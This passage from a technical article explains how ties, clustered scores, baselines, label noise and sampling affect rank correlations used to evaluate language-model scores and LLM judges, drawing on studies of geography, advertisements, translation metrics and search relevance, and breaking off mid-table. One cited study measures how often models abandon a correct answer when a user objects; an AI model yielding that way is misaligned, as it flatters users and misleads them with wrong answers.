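| Temperature | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Precipitation | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
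| Population density | 1.53 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 2.22 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Night-time light | 1.86 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 2.38 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Built-up land | 2.00 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 2.14 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Infant mortality | 2.38 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Expected scores gave a higher ρ in all twelve comparisons. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gain shrinks as the spread grows, from 0.19 on temperature to 0.03 on infant mortality. We would expect this if tightly bunched scores contain more ties and averaging breaks them in the right order. The expected scores for temperature had a spread of 0.47, hardly more than the greedy scores. The model still used only a narrow part of the scale, but averaging gave places more distinct scores within that range.

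Ties could account for the whole gain on temperature, but only if they were very heavy. If the greedy scores were just a coarser version of the expected ones, ties would multiply ρ by about √(1 − T), where T is the fraction of the ranks' sum of squares that ties remove. A fall from 0.89 to 0.70 requires a T of 0.38, which would result if 72% of the places shared a single score. The spread is small enough to make that possible, but the published averages don't show how many places shared each score.

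The same pattern does not hold for GPT-4 Turbo, whose gains were larger on the three topics with the widest spread (0.06 to 0.08) than on the other three (0.02 to 0.04). One reason may be that spread does not reliably indicate how many pairs tie. If half the places had a 2.0 and half a 7.0, the spread would be 2.5 points, but nearly half of all pairs would tie.

Greedy decoding can also put places in the wrong order, and averaging can correct that too. Suppose a model gives one place a 7 with probability 0.4 and a 5 or a 6 with probability 0.3 each, and gives another place a 6 with probability 0.4 and a 7 or an 8 with probability 0.3 each. The greedy scores are 7 and 6, but the expected scores are 6.1 and 6.9.

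Using expected scores instead of greedy ones can change which model looks better. On temperature, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rank correlation was 0.12 lower than GPT-4 Turbo's with greedy scores but 0.03 higher with expected scores. A researcher with only the greedy scores would have concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo knew much less about the world's climate.

### A high ρ can hide badly spaced scores

Averaging can repair the ranking and still leave the distances between scores badly wrong. Licht and colleagues compared models' expected scores for the negativity of campaign advertisements with human reference scores, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. As well as ρ, they computed the root mean squared error. This is the square root of the average squared difference between a score and its reference, so large errors count heavily. These are the results on 100 advertisements, with and without five scored examples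 in the prompt:

| Model | ρ, no examples | Error, no examples | ρ, five examples | Error, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.888 | 0.288 | 0.903 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4o | 0.889 | 0.253 | 0.917 | 0.209 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.906 | 0.134 | 0.918 | 0.165 |

Without examples, Llama's ρ is only 0.018 below Qwen's, a gap small enough to be chance, but Llama's error is more than twice as large. Llama's scores stayed bunched near 0, 0.9 and 1 even after averaging, but they were rarely exactly equal, so tiny differences within each bunch still ranked the advertisements well.

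An invented example shows what this does to an analysis. Three candidates each run two advertisements:

| Candidate | True negativity | Model's scores | True mean | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.92, 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The scores put the six advertisements in the correct order, so ρ is 1. B's campaign is closer in tone to A's than to C's, but the mean scores make B look almost as negative as C and far from A. The root mean squared error is 0.29, the same as Llama's without examples.

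The rank correlation ρ can improve while the error gets worse. Adding examples raised Qwen's ρ slightly but also increased its error. When Llama 3.1 8B rated statements from congressional hearings for grandstanding, adding examples raised its ρ from 0.57 to 0.61 and its error from 0.16 to 0.39.

A large error can also come from a constant offset, such as scoring every text 0.3 too high, which subtracting 0.3 would fix. The reference distances are less certain than the reference order, because Licht and colleagues inferred them from pairwise choices with a statistical model. They reasonably advise that ρ is enough for sorting texts, but that researchers studying how far apart texts are should also check the error. Plotting the scores against the ground truth would show the clusters immediately.

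### Different coefficients can give opposite answers

Researchers who want only the order still have to choose a rank coefficient. The main alternatives to ρ count pairs of items. Among n items there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let C be the number that the scores put in the correct order and W the number that they put in the wrong order. Then

τ-a = (C − W) / N

τ-b = (C − W) / √((N − pairs tied in the scores) × (N − pairs tied in the truth))

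Somers' D = (C − W) / (N − pairs tied in the truth).

The first two are versions of Kendall's τ (tau). A tied pair adds nothing to C or W. It still counts in the denominator of τ-a, so every undecided pair lowers the coefficient. τ-b shrinks the denominator when there are ties on either side. Somers' D excludes pairs that are tied in the truth but keeps pairs that are tied only in the scores. (A second version of Somers' D does the reverse.)

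Gondara and colleagues give an example with three answers, where a is better than b and b is better than c. A judge that can only accept or reject answers accepts a and b and rejects c. It orders two pairs correctly and leaves one tied, so τ-a and Somers' D are both 2/3, while τ-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82, and ρ is 0.87. Someone who wants the best answer has to choose between a and b at random, so they get a only half the time. τ-a reflects this because it is the average of the τ values from the two ways of breaking the tie, 1 and 1/3.

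The difference matters in their experiment, in which three judges evaluated the same answers in five formats. These are DeepSeek V4 Flash's results against reference scores from GPT-4:

| Format | ρ | τ-b | τ-a | Somers' D | Picked a best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.636 | 0.548 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.685 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.406 | 58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.722 | 0.515 | 0.384 | 0.457 | 60.7% |
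| Comparison with a fixed answer | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.315 | 0.369 | 52.6% |
| Tournament | 0.282 | 0.336 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 54.4% |

The accept/reject format is the best by τ-b but the worst by τ-a, Somers' D and the share of best answers picked. The 0 to 100 scale is the best by those three measures. The accept/reject format left the top answer tied for 78% of prompts, compared with 45% on the 0 to 100 scale, so most of the choices based on it were random.

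Qwen's results were similar, except that its τ-b was highest on the 1 to 5 scale, with accept or reject second. Nemotron's τ-b was also highest for accept or reject, but its τ-a for that format ranked third of five, because Nemotron did very badly in the two formats that compare answers directly. Among the three formats that evaluate one answer at a time, accept or reject had the lowest τ-a and the 0 to 100 scale had the highest ρ under all three judges.

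This doesn't prove that ρ is safer than τ-b, because Gondara and colleagues computed ρ once over all 15,406 answers but computed the other coefficients separately for each prompt's three or four answers and averaged them. The pooling may be why ρ agreed with τ-a here, and ρ computed within each prompt could have given a different order.

τ-b is the better choice when ties in the ground truth are real. Suppose experts pass two essays and fail two, and a model does exactly the same. Four of the six pairs are in the correct order and the other two are tied on both sides. τ-b is 1, as it should be, while τ-a is only 0.67. Somers' D is also 1, but it would still be 1 if the model had given the four essays four different scores in the right order, because it ignores what happens within each group.

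Gondara and colleagues recommend τ-a, Somers' D or the share of best answers picked for anyone who uses scores to select items. The practical importance in their own case is less clear, because they could not detect a difference between formats when they trained models on the answers that DeepSeek selected. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did worse than those trained on selections from the 1 to 5 scale in all 12 comparisons, but the differences were too small for them to confirm.

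### Groups that drop out of the average

Like ρ, τ-b is undefined when every item in a group has the same score. Software that skips these groups tends to leave out the difficult ones.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, showed that clustered scores can make the correlation misleading, using programs that score machine translations. For each source text, usually a sentence, they computed τ-b between a program's scores and human experts' scores for the output of about 15 translation systems, then averaged τ-b over the texts. One of the best programs, Metric-X, gives finely graded scores and tied only 0.7% of pairs of English–German translations. They sorted its scores into a few equally wide buckets and used the bucket numbers as scores. The average τ-b rose by a large margin, even though the bucketing only removed information.

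The average correlation rose because translations of similar quality get similar scores, so they often fell into the same bucket. When all of a text's translations fell into one bucket, that text dropped out of the average, which left the texts whose translations differed obviously in quality. Suppose τ-b averages 0.5 on the easy half of the texts and 0.1 on the hard half, so the overall average is 0.3. If all the hard texts drop out, the average rises to 0.5 without any improvement in the scores.

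Leaving out texts whose scores were all tied distorted a published comparison. MaTESe, a program that tied 72% of pairs, had an average τ-b of 0.281 on English–German translations, ahead of Metric-X's 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only the 773 texts on which it had not tied every score, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those same 773 texts, Metric-X averaged 0.296.

The same could happen wherever researchers average correlations over small groups, which is common when language models act as judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for example, computes ρ and τ-b within each query's answers, then averages them across queries. Two judges' averages are comparable only if the averages cover the same queries.

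*Eye of Judgement* (2025) compares models' scores for Russian-language answers with experts' scores. To avoid very small groups, it computes ρ for each model and task type rather than for each criterion. It argues that ties in small samples lower ρ and make it unstable even when the judge agrees perfectly with the expert. This is not quite right, because ρ with mid-ranks can still reach 1 when the judge and the expert tie the same answers. The concern is justified when the judge ties answers that the expert separates, or vice versa.

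### Giving credit for correct ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose a measure that is never undefined. Pairwise accuracy is the share of all pairs that the scores either order correctly or correctly tie:

accuracy = (C + pairs tied in both the scores and the truth) / N.

They illustrate it with six translations that human experts scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One program gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it wrongly separates six pairs that the experts tied. The coefficients disagree about which is better:

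| Measure | One pair reversed | Six ties broken |
|---|---|---|
| τ-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| τ-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Somers' D | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ρ | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Only pairwise accuracy clearly prefers the program that makes a single mistake, although ρ also puts it ahead.

A program with finely graded scores almost never gives two translations exactly the same score, so it gets almost no credit for ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step called tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold, ε. To choose ε, they try the differences that occur in the data and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. This raised Metric-X's accuracy on English–German translations from 0.325 to 0.605 and moved it from 11th place to first.

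The choice of measure mattered most for programs with many ties, including two that asked a language model for a quality score. The GPT-4 version ranked first of 18 by τ-b, sixth by calibrated accuracy, and 15th by an older form of τ that counts every tie in the scores as a mistake. The GPT-3.5 version scored −0.34 by that older measure, but breaking its ties at random would have raised its score to about 0.15, because about half of the tied pairs would have landed in the right order by chance. Its best ε was 15, so calibration treated any two of its scores within 15 points of each other as equal.

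Calibrated accuracy also has weaknesses. The experts had tied 53% of the English–German pairs, so a program that gives every translation the same score gets 0.534, not far below the best result of 0.605. The threshold comes from the same data used for the evaluation, and it doesn't always work on other data. A threshold from 2021 worked nearly as well on the 2022 data for English–German but not for Chinese–English, where the share of ties in the human scores had nearly doubled. Treating close scores as tied can also be inconsistent. With an ε of 1, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 don't tie with each other.

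The measure suits human labels, where many items deserve the same score. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which describes a competition between automatic judges, uses pairwise accuracy with the same rule for ties, alongside ρ and a tie-adjusted τ. Pairwise accuracy with this rule suits measured data such as rainfall less well, because if no two true values are equal, every tie in the judge's scores counts as fully wrong. The judge that accepted a and b would have an accuracy of 0.67, and could raise it to 0.83 on average by breaking its tie at random.

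### When ties are harmless

Ties often make little difference to a ranking as a whole. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' rankings of homeless households with rankings from two questionnaires that services in St. Louis use to decide who needs housing most. Many households had the same questionnaire score. Pokharel and colleagues broke these ties at random ten times for each questionnaire in each of three groups of 325 to 698 households. The lowest ρ between the resulting rankings was 0.983.

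These ties were in questionnaire scores, but the arithmetic is the same for a language model's scores. If we break the same ties at random twice, the two rankings correlate at 1 − T on average. A correlation of 0.983 therefore implies a T of about 0.017, which is what about eight equally used scores would produce. With a T that small, even breaking the ties perfectly could raise ρ with the ground truth only slightly, for example from 0.70 to about 0.71.

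The check was enough to answer Pokharel and colleagues' question. Correlations between the language models' rankings and the questionnaires' rankings ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, and no way of breaking the ties could have produced good agreement.

A judge can pass this check and still leave important choices to chance. DeepSeek's scores from 0 to 100 had about seven effective levels, so if all its ties were broken at random twice, the two rankings would correlate at roughly 0.97, yet its top answer was tied for 45% of prompts. Housing services could have the same problem. If five homes remain and 30 households share the next-highest score, which households get them depends on chance, however stable the overall ranking is.

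The overall ranking also becomes unstable when one score dominates. If the other items all have different scores, the rankings produced by two random tie-breaks correlate at 0.88 when half the items share a score, 0.66 when 70% do, and 0.27 when 90% do.

Ties are harmless when the scores spread over eight or more frequently used values, the sample is large, and the result depends on the whole ranking. They can determine the result when one score covers most of the items, when the groups are small, or when only the top few items matter. They can also determine which of two models or formats comes out ahead if one produces far more ties and the gap between their coefficients is small. To test for this, a researcher can restrict both to the same groups, break the ties at random many times, and check whether the leader changes.

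Breaking ties at random only shows how much of the ranking the scores leave undetermined. GPT-3.5 Turbo could rank places by temperature with a ρ of 0.89, but random tie-breaking would not have revealed this because the order was in the model's probabilities, not its greedy scores.

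## What else can raise or lower the correlation?

A model that gave each of 2,000 places a different score would have no ties. Its ρ would still depend on which places the researchers chose, how accurate their measurements were, and whether the model rated the quality they asked about or a related one that it could estimate more accurately.

### Knowing the region but not the place

Suppose 20 places lie in four regions of five, and every place in a region is denser than every place in the region before it. A model's scores reflect only the order of the regions, with 2.0 for every place in the first, 4.0 in the second, 6.0 in the third and 8.0 in the fourth. Its ρ is 0.97, the highest possible value when the scores are tied in four equal groups.

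Removing the ties barely changes the result:

| What the model does with the five places in a region | ρ over all 20 places | Average ρ within regions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them the same score | 0.97 | undefined |
| Puts them in random order | 0.94 on average | 0 on average |
| Puts them in reverse order | 0.88 | −1 |

Of the 190 pairs of places, 150 combine two different regions, and the model orders all of these correctly. The values in real regions overlap, so knowing the order of the regions raises the correlation less than it does here. It could still raise it a lot for average temperature or infant mortality.

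To measure how well a model distinguishes places within a region, researchers can compute ρ separately in each region and average the results. Each region must contain enough places to limit chance variation in ρ, which has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) when n places are in random order. That is 0.5 for five places and 0.14 for fifty. Buckmann and colleagues compared models' text answers with predictions from the models' hidden states, and for this check they kept only US states with at least 50 counties. For seven statistics other than population, the hidden-state predictions still beat the text answers in most of those states, so their advantage doesn't come only from separating rich states from poor ones.

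Regression can also separate the two kinds of knowledge. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) regresses both the real and the predicted life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries on their personal characteristics. It includes a separate constant for each country to account for the national average.

Machine translation researchers test their coefficients for this problem with programs that are deliberately denied information needed to judge a translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three such "sentinels" from a 2024 competition between programs that score translations. One receives only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score. If its scores still correlate with human scores when researchers pool all the texts, the correlation must come from differences in how hard the texts are to translate. *Analyzing and Evaluating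 Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites work with sentinels as evidence that pooling can make comparisons unfair. For geographic data, a sentinel would receive only the name of the country.

Errors of the same size disturb the rank order more when places have similar true values, as places within a country often do. A low ρ within countries therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks information about those places. Comparing two models, or a model and a sentinel, within the same countries is more informative.

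### What the model takes from the address

Manvi and colleagues shortened the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they did not run a sentinel. They removed the address in one version and kept only its last two parts, the state and the country, in another.

| Prompt | Infant mortality, greedy | Population density, greedy | Infant mortality, expected | Population density, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
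| Complete | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| No address | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| State and country only | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| No list of nearby places | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Including the state and country restores most of the correlation lost on infant mortality and at least half of that lost on population density. Removing the address had a larger effect when the model scored the likability of residents. The correlation between those scores and infant survival fell from 0.47 to 0.34 without the address and returned to 0.48 with the state and country. With expected scores, it hardly changed (0.49, 0.48 and 0.49), so the information was still in the model's probabilities.

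These results suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo relied heavily on regional knowledge, but they don't prove it, because every version without the full address still contained the coordinates and the ten nearest named places, from which the model could recognise a particular town or neighbourhood. The test shows only that the street and city lines add little to the rest of the prompt. On a map of the San Francisco Bay Area, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for residents' intelligence differed between Oakland and Palo Alto, so on that topic at least it did not give one score per state.

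Prompting with only the state and country would give a clearer answer. If ρ were nearly the same as with the complete prompt, most of the correlation would come from regional knowledge.

### Rating something else

A model could also score places by their wealth, whatever it is asked to rate. Rich places tend to have more light at night, better schools and cleaner water, so the scores would correlate with all of these even if the model had no specific information about any of them.

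Partial correlation estimates how much of a correlation remains once a third variable, here wealth, is taken into account. If x is the score, y the true value and z wealth, then

partial ρ = (ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz) / √((1 − ρ_xz²)(1 − ρ_yz²)).

Suppose a model's scores for access to clean water correlate with wealth at 0.80, and true access correlates with wealth at 0.75. Wealth alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 between the scores and true access. The partial correlation controlling for wealth is 0 if the researcher finds a correlation of 0.60, and 0.25 if the researcher finds 0.70.

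Partial correlation controls for wealth only as well as the data measure it. Suppose the model's scores are a perfect ranking by wealth, but the researcher's wealth data correlate with real wealth at only 0.80. The scores then correlate with true water access at 0.75 and with the wealth data at 0.80, while water access correlates with the wealth data at 0.60. The partial correlation is 0.56, although the scores contain no information about water access beyond what wealth implies.

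Comparing topics avoids some of this difficulty. A researcher can correlate the scores for each topic with the true values for every topic. If scores for night-time light predict built-up land as well as the scores for built-up land do, the model may be giving one general rating of how urban a place is. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for rainfall reached a correlation of 0.82. Wealth or urbanity alone would predict rainfall poorly, so that model can't have been using a single rating for everything. Manvi and colleagues also asked for scores on things that hardly vary with location, such as residents' body temperature and the nitrogen in the air. Different models' scores for these agreed little, but they would have agreed if the models had always rated wealth.

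Simple baselines are often easier to interpret than partial correlations. The geography prompt already includes a possible baseline, the distances to the ten nearest named places. In midtown Manhattan all ten are within 1.4 km, while in a desert the tenth may be far away. Ranking locations by the distance to the tenth place requires no language model. If that ranking gave a ρ of 0.60 on population density, a model's 0.76 would look less impressive than it does when compared with zero.

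Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, show how much comparing a result with a baseline can change its interpretation. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, such as how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user objected. They then asked the models to predict these rates. The figures are Pearson correlations averaged over models and tests, and Spearman's coefficient led to the same conclusions.

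| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

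The correlation of 0.24 more likely reflects rough information about how AI assistants behave than modest self-knowledge. The models did as well when the question wasn't about them, and the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour much better than any of its own answers did.

This kind of baseline is hard to beat when models have similar strengths and weaknesses. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in models' test performance was particular to one model, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. The models differed far more on two tests of whether agents follow policies. On those tests, their answers about themselves had higher correlations than their answers about AI agents in general (0.11 compared with −0.09, and 0.22 compared with 0.02), though even the higher correlations were weak.

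### Easy comparisons

The same model will have a higher ρ on a sample that runs from empty steppe to Manhattan than on a sample of large cities, because the wider sample contains many more pairs of places that almost any model would order correctly.

Removing the weakest items can lower the correlation, as it did in a test of search systems. UMBRELA is a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. When its developers and colleagues used it to rank 75 search systems, the ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.89 with one based on human grades, and they concluded that the tool could replace human assessors. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, removed the 15 worst systems, and τ fell to 0.84. Among the best 20 systems, τ was 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite order in the two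 rankings.

Counting pairs explains the first drop. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, of which 1,770 are among the best 60, 105 are among the worst 15, and 900 combine a system from each group. If UMBRELA orders all 900 mixed pairs correctly and is equally good within both groups, with a τ of 0.84, the overall value is

(1,770 × 0.84 + 105 × 0.84 + 900 × 1) / 2,775 = 0.89.

So the bad systems can account for the whole difference. The 0.89 is correct for all 75 systems, but people who build a new system usually want to know whether it beats the best existing ones, and the 0.51 is more relevant to that question.

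For ordinary correlations there is a formula. If r is the correlation in the full sample, and u is the standard deviation of the true values in the smaller sample divided by that in the full one, then

restricted r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the data are bell-shaped and the relationship is a straight line with errors of similar size throughout, an r of 0.80 across all places falls to 0.63 among the half with the highest true values and to 0.48 among the top tenth. It falls because the true values differ less within these groups, though the model's errors are no larger.

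Averages are also easier to compare than single items. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives the example of BLEU, an older program for scoring translations into English. Its correlation with human scores was above 0.9 for whole translation systems but below 0.5 for single segments of text.

A correlation may also weaken once people start changing the items to raise their scores. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every search system used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its own results. The results improved by human standards, but τ fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and was −0.40 among the top five.

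### Errors in the ground truth

Even a perfect model can't correlate perfectly with inaccurate data. Spearman's 1904 paper also contains a correction for this. To correct for errors in the ground truth alone, the researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root of the data's reliability:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability.

Reliability here means the correlation between two independent sets of measurements of the same items. If a model correlates at 0.70 with human labels whose reliability is 0.80, the correlation corrected for the labels' unreliability is 0.78. A perfect model's expected correlation with those labels is only 0.89.

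Spearman derived the rule for errors that are independent of the true values and of each other. Errors in ranks aren't independent in this way. The top item can only move down, and a small measurement error changes a rank a lot where items are close together but hardly at all where they are far apart. This makes almost no difference for bell-shaped data, but it can matter a great deal for clustered data.

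A large sample might be half villages and half cities, with measurements that rank every city above every village but are in random order within each half. Two such sets of measurements correlate at 0.75. A perfect model also correlates with them at 0.75, which the correction raises to only 0.87. A cruder model that gives all villages a 2.0 and all cities an 8.0 scores higher than the perfect one, with a correlation of 0.87 before the correction and 1 after it.

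The corrected value can also exceed 1, for example when the observed correlation is 0.90 and the reliability is 0.77. If two groups of raters share a prejudice, their agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Instead of using the formula, Blandfort and Pawar simulate the noise in their measured rates and compute the correlation a perfect predictor would reach. The models that had seen the exact questions reached a median of 27% of that correlation.

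Licht and colleagues could check their reference scores, which were based on crowdworkers' comparisons, against scores from experts who had rated the same texts one at a time. For the negativity of campaign advertisements, the two sets of human scores correlated at 0.85. Qwen2.5 72B's scores correlated at 0.91 with the crowdworkers' and 0.90 with the experts', so the model agreed with each group more closely than the two groups agreed with each other.

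If the three sets of scores have independent errors, these correlations also imply how closely each set tracks whatever they have in common. For the model the estimate is √(0.91 × 0.90 / 0.85). The same calculation works for the crowdworkers and the experts, and for the survey answers about fear of immigration:

| | Crowd–expert ρ | Model–crowd ρ | Model–expert ρ | Implied for model | Implied for crowd | Implied for experts |
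|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Fear of immigration | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

By this rough estimate, the model was the best of the three raters on advertisements and second to the crowdworkers on immigration. The raters' independence is doubtful, though, because the model and the experts both rated single texts, and all three may react to the same striking words.

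For immigration, Licht and colleagues also checked whether the model's scores or the crowdworkers' were right when the two disagreed. They took 60 pairs of texts that the two sets of scores put in opposite orders by a wide margin. Four annotators judged which text in each pair expressed more fear, without knowing which order came from the model. Their combined verdict favoured the model's order in all but one of the pairs that had a clear winner.

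So some of the apparent model errors that lowered ρ were errors in the reference scores. These results don't show that the model is usually right when it disagrees with people, because the 60 pairs were extreme cases from one dataset, two of the four annotators belonged to the research team, and the four agreed only modestly (0.413, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Missing information

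Sometimes the prompt leaves out information that determined the true value, and the model can't infer it. If two baseball fans both write "great time" and one rates the day an 8 and the other a 10, no reader can tell from those words who gave the higher rating.

Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, argue that this limits predictions of such ratings. They gave GPT models the written comments of 9,961 fans and asked for the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given. GPT-4.1 came within one point for 67% of the fans. Adding an instruction not to give too much weight to isolated complaints raised this to 69%, and switching to the newer GPT 5.2 brought it back to 67%. The type of comment mattered far more. With the best prompt, predictions were within one point for 86% of comments with only positive keywords and 44% of those with only negative ones.

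One fan described an exciting win and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor. The model predicted a 4, but the fan had given an 8. The comment mentions both events but doesn't indicate how much each one affected the fan's score.

Hong and colleagues conclude that no engineering can close this part of the gap. That must be true of some comments, but the size of this part is uncertain. All their models came from one company and gave the fans' comments ratings that were too low on average, so they may all give complaints too much weight. The prompt corrected this slightly, and a better model might correct it more. Having people guess the ratings from the same comments would help. If they did no better than GPT-4.1, the comments would probably be the main limit.

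The study reports agreement within one point instead of rank correlation, and the two can differ widely. About 65% of the fans gave an 8, 9 or 10, so guessing 9 for everyone would have come close to the model's 67%, but ρ is undefined when every guess is the same. The model's scores did reflect the comments, since they were within one point for 85% of the fans who gave a 3. The 86% agreement on positive comments doesn't mean that the model ranks those fans well. If most of them gave similar ratings, it could be within one point for nearly all of them and still have a low ρ.

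### How precise is the coefficient?

A different sample of places would have given a different ρ, and the bootstrap estimates how much ρ would vary. The researcher draws 2,000 places at random from the 2,000 in the study, allowing repeats, and computes ρ. After at least a thousand such draws, the researcher takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the places were independent, GPT-4 Turbo's 0.76 on population density would have a confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.78, but with only 100 places it would widen to about 0.65 to 0.84. Licht and colleagues tested on 100 texts per topic, and the bootstrap standard deviation of ρ was 0.01 to 0.07, so small differences between their models mean little.

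Bootstrapping the difference between two models' coefficients, with the same redrawn places for both, is a better way to compare them than computing a separate interval for each. Some samples are easy for both models, and taking the difference cancels out this shared variation. Separate intervals can overlap even when one model is reliably better.

But places are not independent. Neighbouring places have similar climates and incomes, and a model that misjudges one Indian district will probably misjudge the next one in the same direction. The second error then tells us little that the first did not. A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of the effect. If the sample contains m places per country and the errors within a country correlate at c, the effective sample size is about

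n / (1 + (m − 1)c).

For 2,000 places in 100 countries, with 20 places each and a c of 0.3, the formula gives about 300 independent places. Strictly, it applies to averages, not to ρ, but with 300 independent places the interval around 0.76 would widen to about 0.70 to 0.81. On built-up land, Gemini Pro had a correlation of 0.73 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.71, and nobody could tell from these two numbers alone which model was better. Manvi and colleagues give no intervals with their results.

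A bootstrap can allow for this dependence by redrawing whole countries, or large squares on a map, instead of single places. Buckmann and colleagues likewise kept all counties of a state together in training, because a model trained on a county's neighbours could do well by repeating their values.

Estimating the uncertainty in a rank correlation sometimes requires resampling more than the ranked items. Clarke and Dietz point out that human assessors had graded the results of only 27 queries. A different 27 queries might have changed the ranking based on human grades, particularly among the best systems, where the gaps are small. Computing an interval for τ would therefore require resampling both the queries and the 75 systems.

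## Can finer scores be recovered from the model?

GPT-3.5 Turbo's expected scores for temperature showed that a model can have a finer ranking than its greedy scores reveal. Researchers can look for that ranking in the model's probabilities, repeated answers or pairwise choices, or try to improve the scores with examples or further training. Some of these methods measure the original judgement more precisely, but others ask the model for a different judgement or teach it a new one, so a higher ρ doesn't always mean that the original scores hid a finer ranking.

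### Expected scores

The expected score has this formula:

expected score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)

Here s runs over the values on the scale, and P(s) is the probability of the token for s. The division matters because a model usually gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of a sentence. In this invented example, a model scores two texts from 1 to 9:

| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Other tokens | Σ s × P(s) | Σ P(s) | Expected score |
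|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.75 | 0.95 | 7.11 |
| Text B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 6.90 | 1.00 | 6.90 |

Greedy decoding gives both texts a 7, but A has the higher expected score. Without the division, B would come first only because the model was more likely to answer with a number for B. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), in which GPT-4o grades other models' answers from 0 to 100, gives the formula without the division. In its example, the judge gives 30 a probability of 0.6 and 40 a probability of 0.4, for a score of 34. These probabilities add up to 1, so the division would not change the score.

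The calculation is simplest when every score is a single token. Licht and colleagues chose a scale from 1 to 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. Conde and colleagues report that every whole number from 0 to 999 is one token in GPT-4o, but a decimal takes several.

For a scale from 0.0 to 9.9, computing the exact expected score requires the probabilities of the first digit and, for each possible first digit, the probabilities of the decimal. Manvi and colleagues averaged over the first digit only. Their result is too low by the average decimal, which is between 0 and 0.9. If that average is about the same for all places, the ranking stays the same.

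The shortcut can still put two places in the wrong order. Suppose a model gives one place a 6.8 or a 7.2 with equal probability, and gives another a 6.2 with probability 0.4 or a 7.0 with probability 0.6. The exact expected scores are 7.0 and 6.68, but the averages of the first digits are 6.5 and 6.6. The shortcut also ties two places if the model gives one a 6.2 and the other a 6.8 with certainty, while greedy decoding would separate them. On the geographic topics, the shortcut's benefits evidently outweighed these errors, since ρ rose in every comparison.

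### What the averaging adds

Much of the work on expected scores goes back to G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model first writes its own list of evaluation steps, for example for judging a summary's coherence. The researcher then averages the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and divides the result by the maximum score. The guide says that G-Eval agrees with human ratings better than a plain prompt does, and attributes this to the weighting. But Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that G-Eval's developers did not compare the average with the most probable score. The written steps could have produced some of the improvement.

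Wang and colleagues made the comparison with four judges. The main test was RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. A judge got one point for scoring the better answer higher and half a point for a tie. These are the percentages of points, with and without a short explanation before the score:

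| Judge | Greedy, with explanation | Expected, with explanation | Greedy, without | Expected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
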